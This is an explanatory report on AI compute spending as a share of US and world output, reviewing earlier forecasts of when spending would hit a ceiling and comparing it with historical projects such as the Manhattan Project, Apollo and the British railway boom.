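# Limits on AI spending as a share of world output, and how far they would slow AI progress

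## How much is spent on AI, and why can its share of output not rise forever?

The largest expense in building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is compute, the computing work of training AI models and running them for users, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations or chips. Developers have improved their models largely by using more compute each year, and their spending has grown with it, by about 1.7 times a year on one measure and nearly four times on another. The world economy grows by only a few percent a year, so AI spending takes up a larger share of world output every year. That share cannot pass 100 percent, or in practice come anywhere near it, so growth in AI spending eventually has to slow to roughly the growth rate of the world economy.

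How close that point is depends partly on how large the share already is. Published figures range from 0.5 percent to more than 5 percent, and most of that spread comes from differences in which spending authors count and whose output they divide it by.

### Four sums that all go by the name of AI spending

The smallest sum is the cost of one training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, measured it for 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. They started with the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking, and wrote it down by about 28 percent a year, the rate at which newer chips make old ones less valuable. They then charged each run only for the value lost while it ran, plus electricity.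 On this "amortised" basis, the cost of a frontier run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). A simpler method, which multiplies chip-hours by cloud rental prices, gave costs about twice as high but almost the same growth, a factor of 2.5 a year.

A model's amortised cost can be far lower than the purchase price of its hardware. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million on an amortised basis, but the hardware cost $800 million to acquire. Comparing one model's amortised cost with another's hardware price can therefore show a twentyfold difference between models that cost the same.

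Cottier and colleagues projected from their trend that a training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. That projection is now dated, and it may have been too slow even when they made it. They cite Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that a single run in 2024 would already cost close to $1 billion. The series is hard to update because data on the training compute of closed models are scarce after early 2025, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes.

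A frontier lab, meaning a company or division that trains the most capable models, pays for much more in a year than one training run, because it also needs compute for experiments, failed attempts and answering users. Epoch AI, a research institute, cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much.

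The evidence for Anthropic is better because the company filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, a factor of 3.8, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports a rise of 300 percent, or fourfold, in the April–June quarter alone. Only $2.38 billion of the expense for the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. This also gives a loose upper limit on the cost of a recent training run, since Anthropic's largest run in those six months and all its experiments had to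 fit within roughly $6 billion.

Much larger figures have been reported for Anthropic, including an $807 billion total that MarketWatch calculated. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), this total combines committed and potential spending under contracts with different terms, and Anthropic redacted its own total. Some of the committed money falls due between 2031 and 2045, so the total should not be counted as any one year's spending.

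OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. Many of the owners are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, chiefly Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts these four companies' capital expenditure (capex), their spending on long-lived assets, at just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier. The small difference between the two totals appears to come from Amazon's finance leases, long leases that accountants treat as purchases, which Fitzgerald includes.

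The four companies' forecasts to investors for 2026 add up to $720–740 billion. In May, Epoch AI estimated that hyperscaler capex was growing at a fairly steady 70 percent a year, so third-quarter growth was above that trend. Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, and cloud divisions also buy ordinary servers.

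In their October results, the companies gave no dollar totals for 2027 capital spending (capex). Amazon told investors that it will "spend meaningfully more", and Alphabet repeated its guidance that its capex will "increase significantly". Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects capex of more than $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and a further rise in the first half of 2027, according to *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

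The dollar forecasts for 2027 come from outside the companies. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. Goldman Sachs forecast about $1.1 trillion in August, as reported by 高 (2026) in *AI拉升全球经济，脆弱临界点又在哪？*, and Bank of America's estimate goes as high as $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). These figures are 1.4 to 1.6 times the midpoint of the 2026 guidance. That would be slower growth than in 2026, and slower still if the banks' forecasts cover more than four companies.

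Two companies outside the four have been more specific about future spending. SpaceX, which now owns the AI lab xAI, plans to raise its spending from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times. Oracle expects its capex to peak in fiscal years 2027 and 2028 and fall in 2029.

The largest of the four sums is all AI capex, the total spent worldwide on AI chips and the data centres around them. Epoch AI expected it to approach an annualised $1 trillion in 2026. Epoch AI gives no separate growth rate for this total and relies on the hyperscalers' growth rate of 70 percent. The chip designer Nvidia's AI sales have also grown at about that rate since their jump in 2023.

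Adding these sums together would count some spending twice. When OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, its rent gradually pays back, over several years, capital spending that Microsoft has already reported.

### Why the published shares differ

Epoch AI's figure of nearly $1 trillion is almost 1 percent of gross world product, the yearly output of all economies together, and 3 percent of US GDP. An article that says "1 percent" and another that says "3 percent" may therefore be describing the same amount.

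Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, calculates hyperscalers' capital spending as a share of US GDP. Asianet Newsable reports that his figures rise from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 0.6 percent in 2023 and 1.4 percent in 2025, and reach 3.1 percent in 2027 if consensus forecasts hold. The analysts behind those forecasts expect the share to stay at about 3 percent through 2029, so the steep rise would end in 2027.

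Other economists start from the national accounts, which record investment within a country regardless of who makes it. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, put investment in US data centres and their equipment at 0.5 percent of GDP. Adding factories for chips and other IT hardware brought the figure to 1 percent by mid-2025, and adding all other IT equipment and software brought it to 5 percent. The 0.5 percent figure depends on a rule of thumb. The statistics report data-centre construction but not the equipment inside, so Aldasoro and colleagues assume that the equipment costs three times as much as the building. Alphabet's split in the third quarter of 2026 was closer to two to one, with 65 percent spent on servers and networking and 35 percent on data centres. However, one quarter at one company is a weak test,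 because companies put up buildings before filling them with servers.

The highest figure in circulation, 5.6 percent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2026, comes from the Dutch bank ING. Portfolio's *Ez most a húsz legnagyobb kérdés 2027-re, melyekre mindenki keresi a választ* (2026) reported it in Hungarian in late November. Like the bulletin's 5 percent, it covers investment in data centres, computers and software, and it is a poor measure of AI spending, mainly because it includes software. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, economists at the Bank of Italy, report in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) that US companies invest roughly three times as much in software as in computer hardware. Much of that software is for payroll and similar tasks rather than AI. The previous peak of the bulletin's broad measure came in 2000, long before companies bought chips to train language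 models.

In a separate estimate, Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer investment as a share of GDP, attributes everything above it to AI, and adds data-centre construction and networking equipment. Epoch AI acknowledges that this method understates AI spending if companies cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI, and overstates it if they buy more ordinary computers too. The raw series at least shows the order of magnitude. Investment in computer equipment rose by 0.3 percentage points of GDP between mid-2023 and the second quarter of 2025, according to Econbrowser's *Prospects for Computer Equipment Investment* (2025).

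| Share | What it counts | Output and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | US data centres with equipment | US GDP, 2025 | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| 1% | The same, plus factories for IT hardware | US GDP, mid-2025 | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| 1.4% | Hyperscaler capex | US GDP, 2025 | Slok, in Asianet Newsable |
| 3.1% | Hyperscaler capex (forecast) | US GDP, 2027 | Slok, in Asianet Newsable |
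| 3% | All AI capex worldwide | US GDP, 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Almost 1% | All AI capex worldwide | Gross world product, 2026 | Epoch AI |
| 5% | All US investment in IT, including software | US GDP, mid-2025 | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| 5.6% | US data centres, computers and software | US GDP, second quarter of 2026 | ING, in Portfolio |

US figures for AI spending include imports, so spending equal to 3 percent of US GDP does not mean that 3 percent of US output goes into AI. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports. When a US company installs a server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by the price of the server, and the purchase itself adds nothing to US GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues find that the AI boom gave US demand an exceptional boost in 2025 but contributed less to US growth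 than the investment figures suggest, because factories abroad make and assemble most of the hardware.

Company figures have the opposite problem. Hyperscalers build in many countries, and Epoch AI puts the US part of their capex at about 70 percent, so dividing all of it by US GDP overstates the share of GDP they spend inside the United States.

The world figure is more suitable for estimating a ceiling, the highest share that is possible or worth paying, because the world produces every chip it buys and trade between countries cancels out. The US ratio gives some indication of the burden on the country whose companies lead the spending, but other countries produce a good part of the goods those companies buy.

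### From spending to compute

Spending affects AI progress mainly through the compute that it buys. The link is a multiplication of yearly growth factors:

**compute growth = spending growth × price-performance growth**

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance, the compute that one dollar of hardware buys, rises by about 30 percent a year. By definition, growth in newly bought compute is growth in spending multiplied by growth in price-performance. If spending grows 1.7 times in a year, newly bought compute should therefore grow 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2 times. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed compute actually grew 2.7 times in 2025. Perhaps chips improved faster than usual that year, or other buyers raised their spending faster than the hyperscalers did. The figures used in this calculation are also rough.

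The compute used in a single training run also depends on time, because the same chips do twice the work if they run twice as long. In the data that Cottier and colleagues used, training runs had been getting about 1.2 times longer each year. This factor applies when cost means the purchase price of the cluster, which stays the same however long a run lasts. Amortised cost already rises with the length of the run, so multiplying by the factor again would count the extra time twice. Since amortised cost grew 2.4 times a year, spending on hardware purchases should have grown 2.4 / 1.2 = 2.0 times a year. Cottier and colleagues measured 2.5, and attributed the discrepancy to the different models in the two samples.

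A lab can also outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips, weighted by their power, tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 percent of that stock and keep quadrupling their compute while the total triples. Within five years they would hold about 80 percent. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the total, and fourfold growth would require total capex to more than double each year, or to triple if price-performance improved by 30 percent a year. The growth of a lab's spending, at threefold or fourfold a year, is therefore the wrong number to extrapolate against world output, because part of it is a transfer from other users of chips.

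Physical compute is still only part of what a developer has to work with. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with fewer operations, and the yearly fall in the compute required goes by the name of algorithmic progress. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

**effective compute growth = compute growth × algorithmic progress**

Of all these factors, spending is the one that the size of the economy limits directly.

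### The years left before a ceiling

Suppose that AI spending is a share *s* of output today, that spending grows by a factor *g* each year and output by a factor *y*. The share then grows by *g*/*y* each year, and after *t* years it is *s* × (*g*/*y*)^*t*. Setting this equal to a ceiling *c* and solving for *t* gives the time left:

**t = ln(c / s) / ln(g / y)**

If all AI capex is 1 percent of gross world product and the ceiling is, for illustration, 2 percent, the share can double before it reaches the ceiling. If spending grows by a factor of 1.7 a year and output by a factor of 1.05, both in current prices, the doubling time *t* is ln 2 / ln(1.7/1.05) = 0.693 / 0.482, or about 1.4 years.

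The assumed growth of output has little effect on how long AI spending's share of output takes to double. For the United States in 2027, ING forecasts real growth of 2.3 percent and inflation of 2.4 percent, or 4.8 percent together, according to SteelOrbis' *ING forecasts resilient global growth in 2027* (2026). The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow 3.4 percent in real terms, as newmoney's *Παγκόσμια οικονομία* (2026) reports, so world growth including inflation may well be above 5 percent. Raising the assumption to 7 percent lengthens the doubling time only from 1.4 years to 1.5. The growth of spending matters much more. If spending grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, which is within the range that the forecasts for 2027 imply, the share takes 1.9 years to double.

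The formula works only if the share and the growth rate describe the same spending. ING's 5.6 percent of US GDP covers investment in data centres, computers and software, and most of that is growing much more slowly than the hyperscalers' spending, which is growing 1.7 times a year. The comparable broad measure in the bulletin was 5 percent of GDP a year earlier. Combining the 5.6 percent with the hyperscalers' growth rate would wrongly imply that this broad investment will reach 10 percent of GDP in little more than a year.

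The time until AI spending reaches its ceiling depends on the logarithm of the ceiling, so even large disagreements about the ceiling make little difference to it. At present growth, each doubling of the ceiling adds 1.4 years. Spending would reach 10 percent of gross world product in 4.8 years. It would reach 100 percent, with people producing nothing except chips and data centres, in less than ten years.

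## What happened to earlier predictions that AI spending would hit a limit?

Researchers have been estimating when AI spending would hit a limit since 2018, and some of their dates have passed. The earliest forecasts relied on an analysis OpenAI published in May 2018, showing that the compute used in the largest AI projects grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. Compute doubled about every three and a half months, or grew slightly more than tenfold a year.

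### Forecasts that assumed tenfold growth

Carey (2018), in a guest post for the research project AI Impacts, asked how long anyone could afford the growth in compute per project. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. Compute per project was rising tenfold every 0.97 years, while the price of a given amount of compute was falling tenfold every 4 years on the long-run trend, or every 12 years on the recent one. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest project was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

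This step contains a small error because Carey's footnote uses 0.97, the number of years per tenfold rise, as the number of tenfold rises per year. The correct range is 1.05 to 1.28 years, which brings the resulting dates forward by three to six months.

Carey then set two limits on spending. Amazon and Google each had a research budget of about $20 billion a year, so Carey took $20 billion as the most a company could spend on one project. For the US government the limit was $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, roughly the share Carey thought the Manhattan Project had taken. Going from $10 million to $20 billion takes 3.3 tenfold increases, or about 3.7 to 4.6 years, and going to $200 billion takes 4.3, or 4.9 to 6 years. The often-quoted upper end of ten years requires both a government budget and new hardware that makes compute a thousand times cheaper than the normal trend would.

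Carey's estimates implied that companies would reach their spending limit between spring 2022 and early 2023, and the US government by mid-2024. Carey described these dates as upper bounds and noted that the trend could stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than expected. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had just told a congressional hearing that he expected the trend to last another five years on existing hardware. Carey thought this prediction was bold because companies would run out of money before the five years were up.

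In *AI and Compute*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the trend to an absurd result, in which the largest model would cost as much as the whole of US GDP by June 2026. They used a doubling time of 3.4 months and Google's advertised cloud price of about $450 per petaFLOPS-day (a day's work for a computer that performs 10^15 operations a second). On their trend line, the largest model at the end of 2021 would need just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. The cost would then reach US GDP after about 16 more doublings, which take four and a half years.

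Cheaper compute would delay the date only slightly, to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years and to May 2027 if it doubled every two. Nobody would spend that much on one model, so they expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest, and they pointed to signs that the slowdown had already begun.

Lohn and Musser also calculated a limit from the supply of chips. They estimated that 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year, and found that by December 2025 one model on the trend would occupy every such chip for three years. Their estimate of the supply was probably far too high. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites public estimates that Nvidia shipped about 500,000 of its leading H100 chips in 2023 and 2 million in 2024, though the H100 was only one product and was more powerful than the chips Lohn and Musser had in mind. But a tenfold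 error in the supply moves their date by only about a year, because demand on the trend line grows more than tenfold in that time.

### The trend broke while training was still cheap

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days to train, only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. At Carey's growth rate, the record should have risen several hundredfold between the two. That comparison exaggerates the slowdown, because AlphaGo Zero seems to have been an unusually large project for its year. Lohn and Musser's trend line, which has nearly the same slope but starts from a lower level, gives 20,000 petaFLOPS-days for the date of GPT-3's release, still more than five times what GPT-3 used.

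The gap had widened by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, or about 230,000 petaFLOPS-days, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. The trend line for that date was nearly 20 million petaFLOPS-days, more than eighty times higher.

Costs were even further from the predicted limits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), using Epoch AI's database, puts the cost of a single training run at $50,000 for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. GPT-3 cost about one ten-thousandth of Carey's limit for a company, and even the full purchase price of GPT-4's hardware, $800 million, was one twenty-fifth of it. A single run was also predicted to cost as much as annual US GDP in June 2026. In the first half of that year, Anthropic spent roughly $6 billion on compute for all its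 research, training and internal use, about one five-thousandth of US GDP.

Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break and that growth would slow rather than stop. But the ceiling cannot explain the slowdown, which began when spending was one ten-thousandth of that limit. More ordinary obstacles are more plausible causes. *On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 forum post replying to Carey, pointed out that companies might be reluctant to take the money from other research, as they would have to. Lohn and Musser thought the main obstacle was arguably moving data between the thousands of chips working on one model. They also noticed that OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products such as Codex, a program that writes code, instead of simply training a bigger model.

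Part of the slowdown may also only reflect which projects OpenAI counted. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected more than a hundred milestone models and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or fourfold a year. Growth in this wider set had never been tenfold a year.

Later estimates are close to Sevilla and colleagues' rate. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) gave a doubling time of seven months, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives growth of four to five times a year. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute also grew at a similar rate, roughly 4.5 times a year, while cost grew almost 3 times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* had found similar cost growth for 2009–2022, a factor of 3.2 a year, whereas Carey's figures imply a factor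 of five to eight.

### Slower growth moved the limit into the 2030s

In Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla (2022) repeated Carey's calculation with the six-month doubling time. They asked when growth would revert to the pace of Moore's law, which they took to be a doubling about every 20 months. If the price of compute fell tenfold every 12 years, the fast trend could last about 8 more years. It could last 12 years if the price fell tenfold every 7 years and specialised chips helped somewhat, or 18 years if the price fell tenfold every 4 years and the chips helped more. They gave these cases weights of 75, 20 and 5 percent, so their most likely date was around 2030.

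Unlike Lohn and Musser, they modelled a gradual decline, in which growth starts to fall immediately and is roughly halfway between the two rates at the "reversion date". Their median projection for the largest model of 2025 was 8 × 10^25 operations, with a range up to 1.4 × 10^26. This was too low. Outside estimates for xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both trained in 2024, are about 3 × 10^26, about twice the top of the range. After three years, the decline that the model assumed had not appeared.

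*The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Lennart Heim, a co-author of both papers, warned in 2023 that the hardware for one frontier model could in theory cost more than US GDP around the mid-2030s. His date can be reproduced by starting from GPT-4's $800 million of hardware in 2023 and tripling the cost every year, which takes it past $30 trillion in a little under ten years. Only a year or so before Heim's warning, Lohn and Musser had predicted that the cost would pass US GDP in 2026 or 2027. Both predictions used the same ceiling, and nearly all of the difference comes from replacing growth of more than tenfold a year with growth of about threefold.

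Heim did not expect spending to get that far. He told Meyer that a model would have to be quite capable to justify a training run costing 1 percent of GDP. His ceiling therefore depends on what the model can do, whereas Carey had set one in advance based on research budgets and the Manhattan Project.

In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Martens (2024) extrapolated the growth in training costs that Cottier and colleagues had measured. If costs kept growing at that rate from the most expensive models of 2023, a single training run would cost $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. Martens estimated that the hardware would cost about ten times as much as a run, or $500 billion in 2030, and assumed that five companies would each build their own. The total would be $2.5 trillion in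 2030 and $250 trillion in 2035, which he gives as 7 percent and 160 percent of world GDP.

The 7 percent figure for 2030 is wrong as a share of world GDP. Martens projects world GDP of $143 trillion that year, and $2.5 trillion is 1.7 percent of that. It is 7 percent of world investment, which he projects at $36 trillion. The 160 percent figure for 2035 is a share of GDP, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. The corrected 2030 figure looks much less extreme, since total AI capex is already approaching 1 percent of gross world product in 2026.

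Martens also proposed an earlier limit, at $1 trillion of AI investment. If AI raises productivity by 3 percent in the 90 percent of the economy outside the digital sector, output rises by 2.7 percent. If digital companies capture half of that gain, then to earn back $1 trillion they need customers with a combined GDP of a little over $70 trillion, nearly the whole output of the advanced economies.

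AI capex has now roughly reached that level, and forecasts for 2027 are higher. This does not refute Martens, because companies can invest for some time before they learn whether the returns will come. But his test is too strict, since it requires one year's gain to repay the whole investment, and a lasting rise in productivity would keep producing returns in later years. A short payback period would be justified if AI chips lost all their value in 8.5 months, as Martens states. He attributes that figure to Cottier and colleagues, but they wrote hardware down by only about 28 percent a year.

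| Forecast | Growth assumed | Limit and date | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | Cost up tenfold every 1.1–1.4 years | $20 billion in 2022–23, $200 billion in 2023–24 | GPT-4's run cost about $40 million in 2023 |
| Lohn and Musser | Compute doubles every 3.4 months | US GDP between June 2026 and May 2027 | Compute fell behind the trend by 2020 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Compute doubles every 6 months, then slows | Reversion most likely around 2030 | Largest runs above the range for 2025 |
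| Heim, in Meyer | Cost roughly triples each year | US GDP around the mid-2030s | Open |
| Martens | Cost up 2.4–2.6 times a year | 160 percent of world GDP in 2035 | Open |

Other extrapolations to 2030 differed widely even on how costs would grow. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI told Meyer that the median projection was $140 billion of hardware for the most expensive model, and called that projection naive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects $200 billion for the chips and servers of the largest system. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) described trillion-dollar training runs as possible by the end of the decade.

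People inside the industry also sometimes made predictions that were too high. Dario Amodei suggested in 2023 that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025, but his company, Anthropic, spent $2.33 billion on all its compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. His figure is more plausible as the purchase price of a cluster than as the cost of a training run.

### What slower compute growth did to progress

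Some of the early authors also predicted what would happen to AI once compute growth slowed. Ben Garfinkel, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in response to OpenAI's analysis that recent advances had needed far more compute than people had realised. He concluded that each unit of compute had achieved less than they thought, and that progress could not keep its pace once compute growth slowed. *On AI and Compute* disagreed with his pessimism. Its author expected that even if growth slowed, some project would use about 10^25 operations within five years, which is a rough estimate of what a human brain performs in 18 years. GPT-4 passed that mark four years after the prediction.

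According to Lohn and Musser, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet 25-fold between 2012 and 2018, while the compute used in the largest projects rose 300,000-fold. They concluded that algorithms were unlikely to make up for a slowdown in compute growth, and that researchers would turn to specific applications such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

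General-purpose models nevertheless kept improving. Meyer describes GPT-3 as accurate enough to power a code generator, GPT-3.5 as convincing enough for the first ChatGPT, and GPT-4 as better at reasoning and able to handle more than text. Martens notes that by 2024 the best models were close to or above human level on benchmarks of image recognition, language understanding and mathematics.

The continued progress doesn't show that compute growth matters little, because nobody knows how good the models of 2023 would have been if compute had kept growing tenfold a year. The slowdown was also mild compared with the one a spending ceiling would cause. Compute doubled about 3.4 times a year on OpenAI's trend and has doubled about twice a year since. Besiroglu and colleagues expect growth to revert to the pace of Moore's law under a ceiling, which would mean only 0.6 doublings a year.

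## How large a share of output could AI spending reach?

Total AI capex is now almost 1 percent of gross world product. To estimate how much higher that share could go, most authors have looked at what countries spent on earlier projects and investment booms, and some have asked what highly capable AI would be worth to its users. The historical examples alone range widely, from 0.4 percent of US GDP for the first atomic bombs to more than a third for the Second World War. Some of the best-known figures also come from confusing different measures.

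### What earlier projects and booms cost

Published estimates of peak spending on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, are 0.4 percent and about 1 percent of US GDP. The lower estimate comes from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), and compares the project's most expensive year with a single year's GDP. Carey used the higher estimate to set a limit of $200 billion for a US government AI project. Carey describes this 1 percent as peak spending, but cites Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, who divided three years of costs, $2 billion in all, by the GDP of 1945 alone. Those costs average about 0.3 percent of GDP a year, which is consistent with a peak of 0.4 percent. With the peak-year share, Carey's limit would have been $80 billion.

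Spending on the Apollo Moon programme is usually given as 0.5 or 0.8 percent of GDP, or as 2.2 percent of federal spending. The Congressional Research Service puts peak spending on Apollo itself at 0.4 percent of GDP, or $3.0 billion, in fiscal year 1966.

The other two figures cover everything that NASA, the US space agency, did that year. Carey divides a NASA budget of $4.5 billion by a GDP of $815 billion, which gives 0.55 percent. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an Epoch AI article by Berg and Ho (2025), uses 0.8 percent, which would require a budget of about $6.5 billion at that GDP. NASA's outlays in fiscal 1966 were about $5.9 billion, or 0.7 percent of the same GDP. Dividing them by output in the fiscal year itself, which ended in June, gives a share closer to 0.8 percent, so Berg and Ho probably used outlays.

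The table uses peak-year shares. The figures for telecoms, housing and railways cover investment, while the war figure covers all US defence spending, including soldiers' pay.

| Episode | Peak share of national GDP | Duration | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | 5 fiscal years, 1942–46 | US government |
| Apollo | 0.4% (all of NASA: 0.55–0.8%) | 14 fiscal years, 1960–73 | US government |
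| US telecoms boom | About 1.2% in 2000 | About 5 years | Telecoms companies, their shareholders and lenders |
| US housing boom | 6.6% in 2005 | About 10 years | Home buyers, mostly with mortgages |
| British railway boom | About 6–7% in the late 1840s | About 5 years | Railway shareholders |
| US mobilisation in the Second World War | About 37% | About 4 years | US government, through taxes and borrowing |

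The US housing boom is weaker evidence than its 6.6 percent of GDP suggests, because housing investment is usually between 4 and 5 percent. The boom added only about 2 percentage points. Railway investment in Britain grew several-fold within a few years, which makes it the closest peacetime precedent for AI in both speed and size.

Governments can also keep spending heavily on a technology after the project that created it ends. Carey estimates that the US spent 4.5 percent of GDP on nuclear weapons "for several years" after the Manhattan Project. Carey multiplies the weapons' average share of defence spending in 1947–52 (30 percent) by defence spending's share of GDP in 1952 (15 percent). But defence spending was much lower before the Korean War began in 1950, so 4.5 percent can only be right for the end of that period.

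### What a Manhattan or Apollo budget would buy

Berg and Ho worked out how much compute the US government could gather if it pooled private companies' chips and spent as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or NASA did at their peaks. In 2025 this meant $122 billion or $244 billion a year. They calculated what three years at the higher level would buy, used for a single training run of 100 days:

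**0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP**

The first factor, 0.8, is the share of the budget spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each year's chips offering 30 percent more compute per dollar than the previous year's. The price-performance figure is for Nvidia's H100 chip, and 8.64 million seconds is 100 days. The chips achieve 40 percent of their theoretical speed, and the final 2 accounts for their running twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The result is nearly 6,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be half as large and so would buy half as much compute, about 6 × 10^28 operations.

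Berg and Ho also extrapolated Nvidia's sales and estimated that the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. They say these chips could perform 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so under the formula's assumptions the total would be closer to 2 × 10^29. That is also the article's headline estimate, and would put the project about two years ahead of the existing trend.

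Berg and Ho don't expect electricity to prevent this. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption, but developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The assumption that 80 percent of the money buys hardware looks somewhat generous. Using Alphabet's recent share of 65 percent would lower the first estimate to about 10^29 operations. Berg and Ho also leave out the rise in chip prices that such large orders could cause. They acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

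Private companies have since overtaken this hypothetical budget. Three years at $244 billion a year is $732 billion, about what the four largest hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026 alone. Even if part of that spending goes to uses other than AI or to other countries, Apollo's share of GDP no longer works as a ceiling for total AI spending.

A government could still contribute by pooling the country's compute. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would make the largest project four to five times bigger, equivalent to about a year of growth. Their calculation is therefore more informative about the largest possible training run than about how much the world could spend on AI.

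### Where the historical comparisons break down

Railways kept working for decades after investors had paid for them, while AI chips lose most of their value within a few years. Cottier and colleagues assumed that AI hardware loses 28 percent of its value each year. At that rate, a country whose output grows 5 percent a year has to spend about 33 percent of its AI hardware's value annually to keep the hardware growing as fast as output. It would have to spend only 7.5 percent on railway track that lasts 40 years and loses 2.5 percent of its value annually.

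Britain could therefore stop building after a few years and still have a railway network. If AI companies stopped buying chips, their hardware would lose nearly three quarters of its value in four years. Only about two thirds of the spending loses value this quickly, because data-centre buildings and power connections last longer. So a country that spent a given share of its output on railways for one or two years could not necessarily afford to spend the same share on AI every year.

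But the short life of chips also makes a sudden collapse in spending less likely. Funding for the Manhattan Project and Apollo rose and then fell quickly, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government could stop spending once it had built the bomb or reached the Moon, but a company has to keep replacing its chips to keep earning money from its data centres.

The historical shares are also shares of one country's output. The US economy is a little over a quarter of the world economy, so 6.6 percent of US GDP is less than 2 percent of gross world product. AI spending could reach 6 or 7 percent of gross world product only if the rest of the world, on average, committed as large a share as Britain did in its railway boom, or if the United States committed far more. Savers or customers in other countries would have to provide much of the money, even if those countries didn't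 build the data centres.

Another reason the government projects are a poor guide to private spending is that they never had to earn a return. Planners first expected the Manhattan Project to cost about $148 million, but it cost $2.2 billion. In February 1944, congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about the project gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check".

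The service points out that the government was the only customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. Federal research on energy technology had to produce things that private buyers wanted, and its funding peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP. Like the energy programme, AI companies need paying customers, but investors have already given them far more money.

Railways and telecoms are better comparisons because private investors paid for them. But at the peak of each boom, investors committed money before they knew what it would earn, and spending fell when returns were lower than they had hoped. The peaks show how much investors will risk for a year or two, while the share of output they are willing to keep spending could be much lower.

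### The ceilings in two forecasting models

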